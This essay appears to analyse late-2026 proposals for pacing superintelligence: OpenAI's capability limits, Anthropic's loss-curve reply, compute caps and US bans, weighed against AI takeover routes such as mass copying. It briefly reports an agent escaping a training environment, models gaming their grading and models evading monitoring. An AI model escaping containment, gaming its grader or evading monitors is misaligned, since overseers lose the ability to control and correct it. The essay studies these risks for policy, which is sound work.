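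On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a broader measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*: limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. The limits would apply even to AI that shared our aims, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

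The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI argues that careful companies will lose ground unless everyone follows the same rules. As an example, it says it was put at a real disadvantage when it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after an agent escaped from a training environment in September. The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

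Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such a forecast would help prevent the release of a superhuman model, because a company could stop before reinforcement learning taught the model to act as a capable agent.

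Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

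A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's models show the same problem on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warns that developers could change their scores by altering how they train or test a model. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. Finally, a limit on loss would encourage companies to improve their models through reinforcement learning instead, which could be more dangerous. This objection is stronger if Christiano is right that such training teaches models to game their grading.

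Perplexity alone would therefore be a poor warning sign for most routes that need no self-improvement. It doesn't change with the number of copies running or how long they think. The kind of brain-like system Byrnes expects might not learn by predicting text at all. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements, so he and Kaplan disagree less than the argument over perplexity suggests. According to oaoage, Anthropic favours tracking models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two would help with a superhuman release, but none of the three measures the number of copies.

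Outsiders have already learned something about internal models from the exchange. Anthropic's charts include three models it had not released, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

### Limits on computing power and proposed bans

Another approach is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little, because companies will try to relabel capabilities research as something else. They would exempt some safety work and product development, as well as outside access to models, which spreads power and information more widely.

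A cap of this kind would delay a superhuman release whether people or AI did the research, but it could make mass copying easier. If a company had to cut the share of its chips used to improve its models from half to a tenth, the share left for everything else would rise from 50% to 90%. If it used all of that to serve customers, it could run 1.8 times as many copies. Anthropic has proposed publishing how companies divide their computing power, which would at least let outsiders see such a shift.

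Some American legislators want outright bans. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban has become law.

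A ban on superintelligence targets the release of a superhuman system, provided that someone can recognise the system before it is running. It would do less to prevent a takeover by very many copies of a system no more capable than a skilled person, unless the precursor traits covered that system. An overhang would also be hard to catch, because a model that was legal when its developer tested it might cross the line when someone found a better way to use it. A pause in development could enlarge the overhang if companies kept buying chips.

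A ban on recursive self-improvement would leave all three routes open, since none of them needs it. It would still slow AI development if it stopped AI from helping with research. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean only fully autonomous self-improvement, and a ban on that alone would not slow down companies whose researchers still choose the research directions. Under either ban, a company could run as many copies of its existing models as its chips allowed, as long as they worked on something other than AI.
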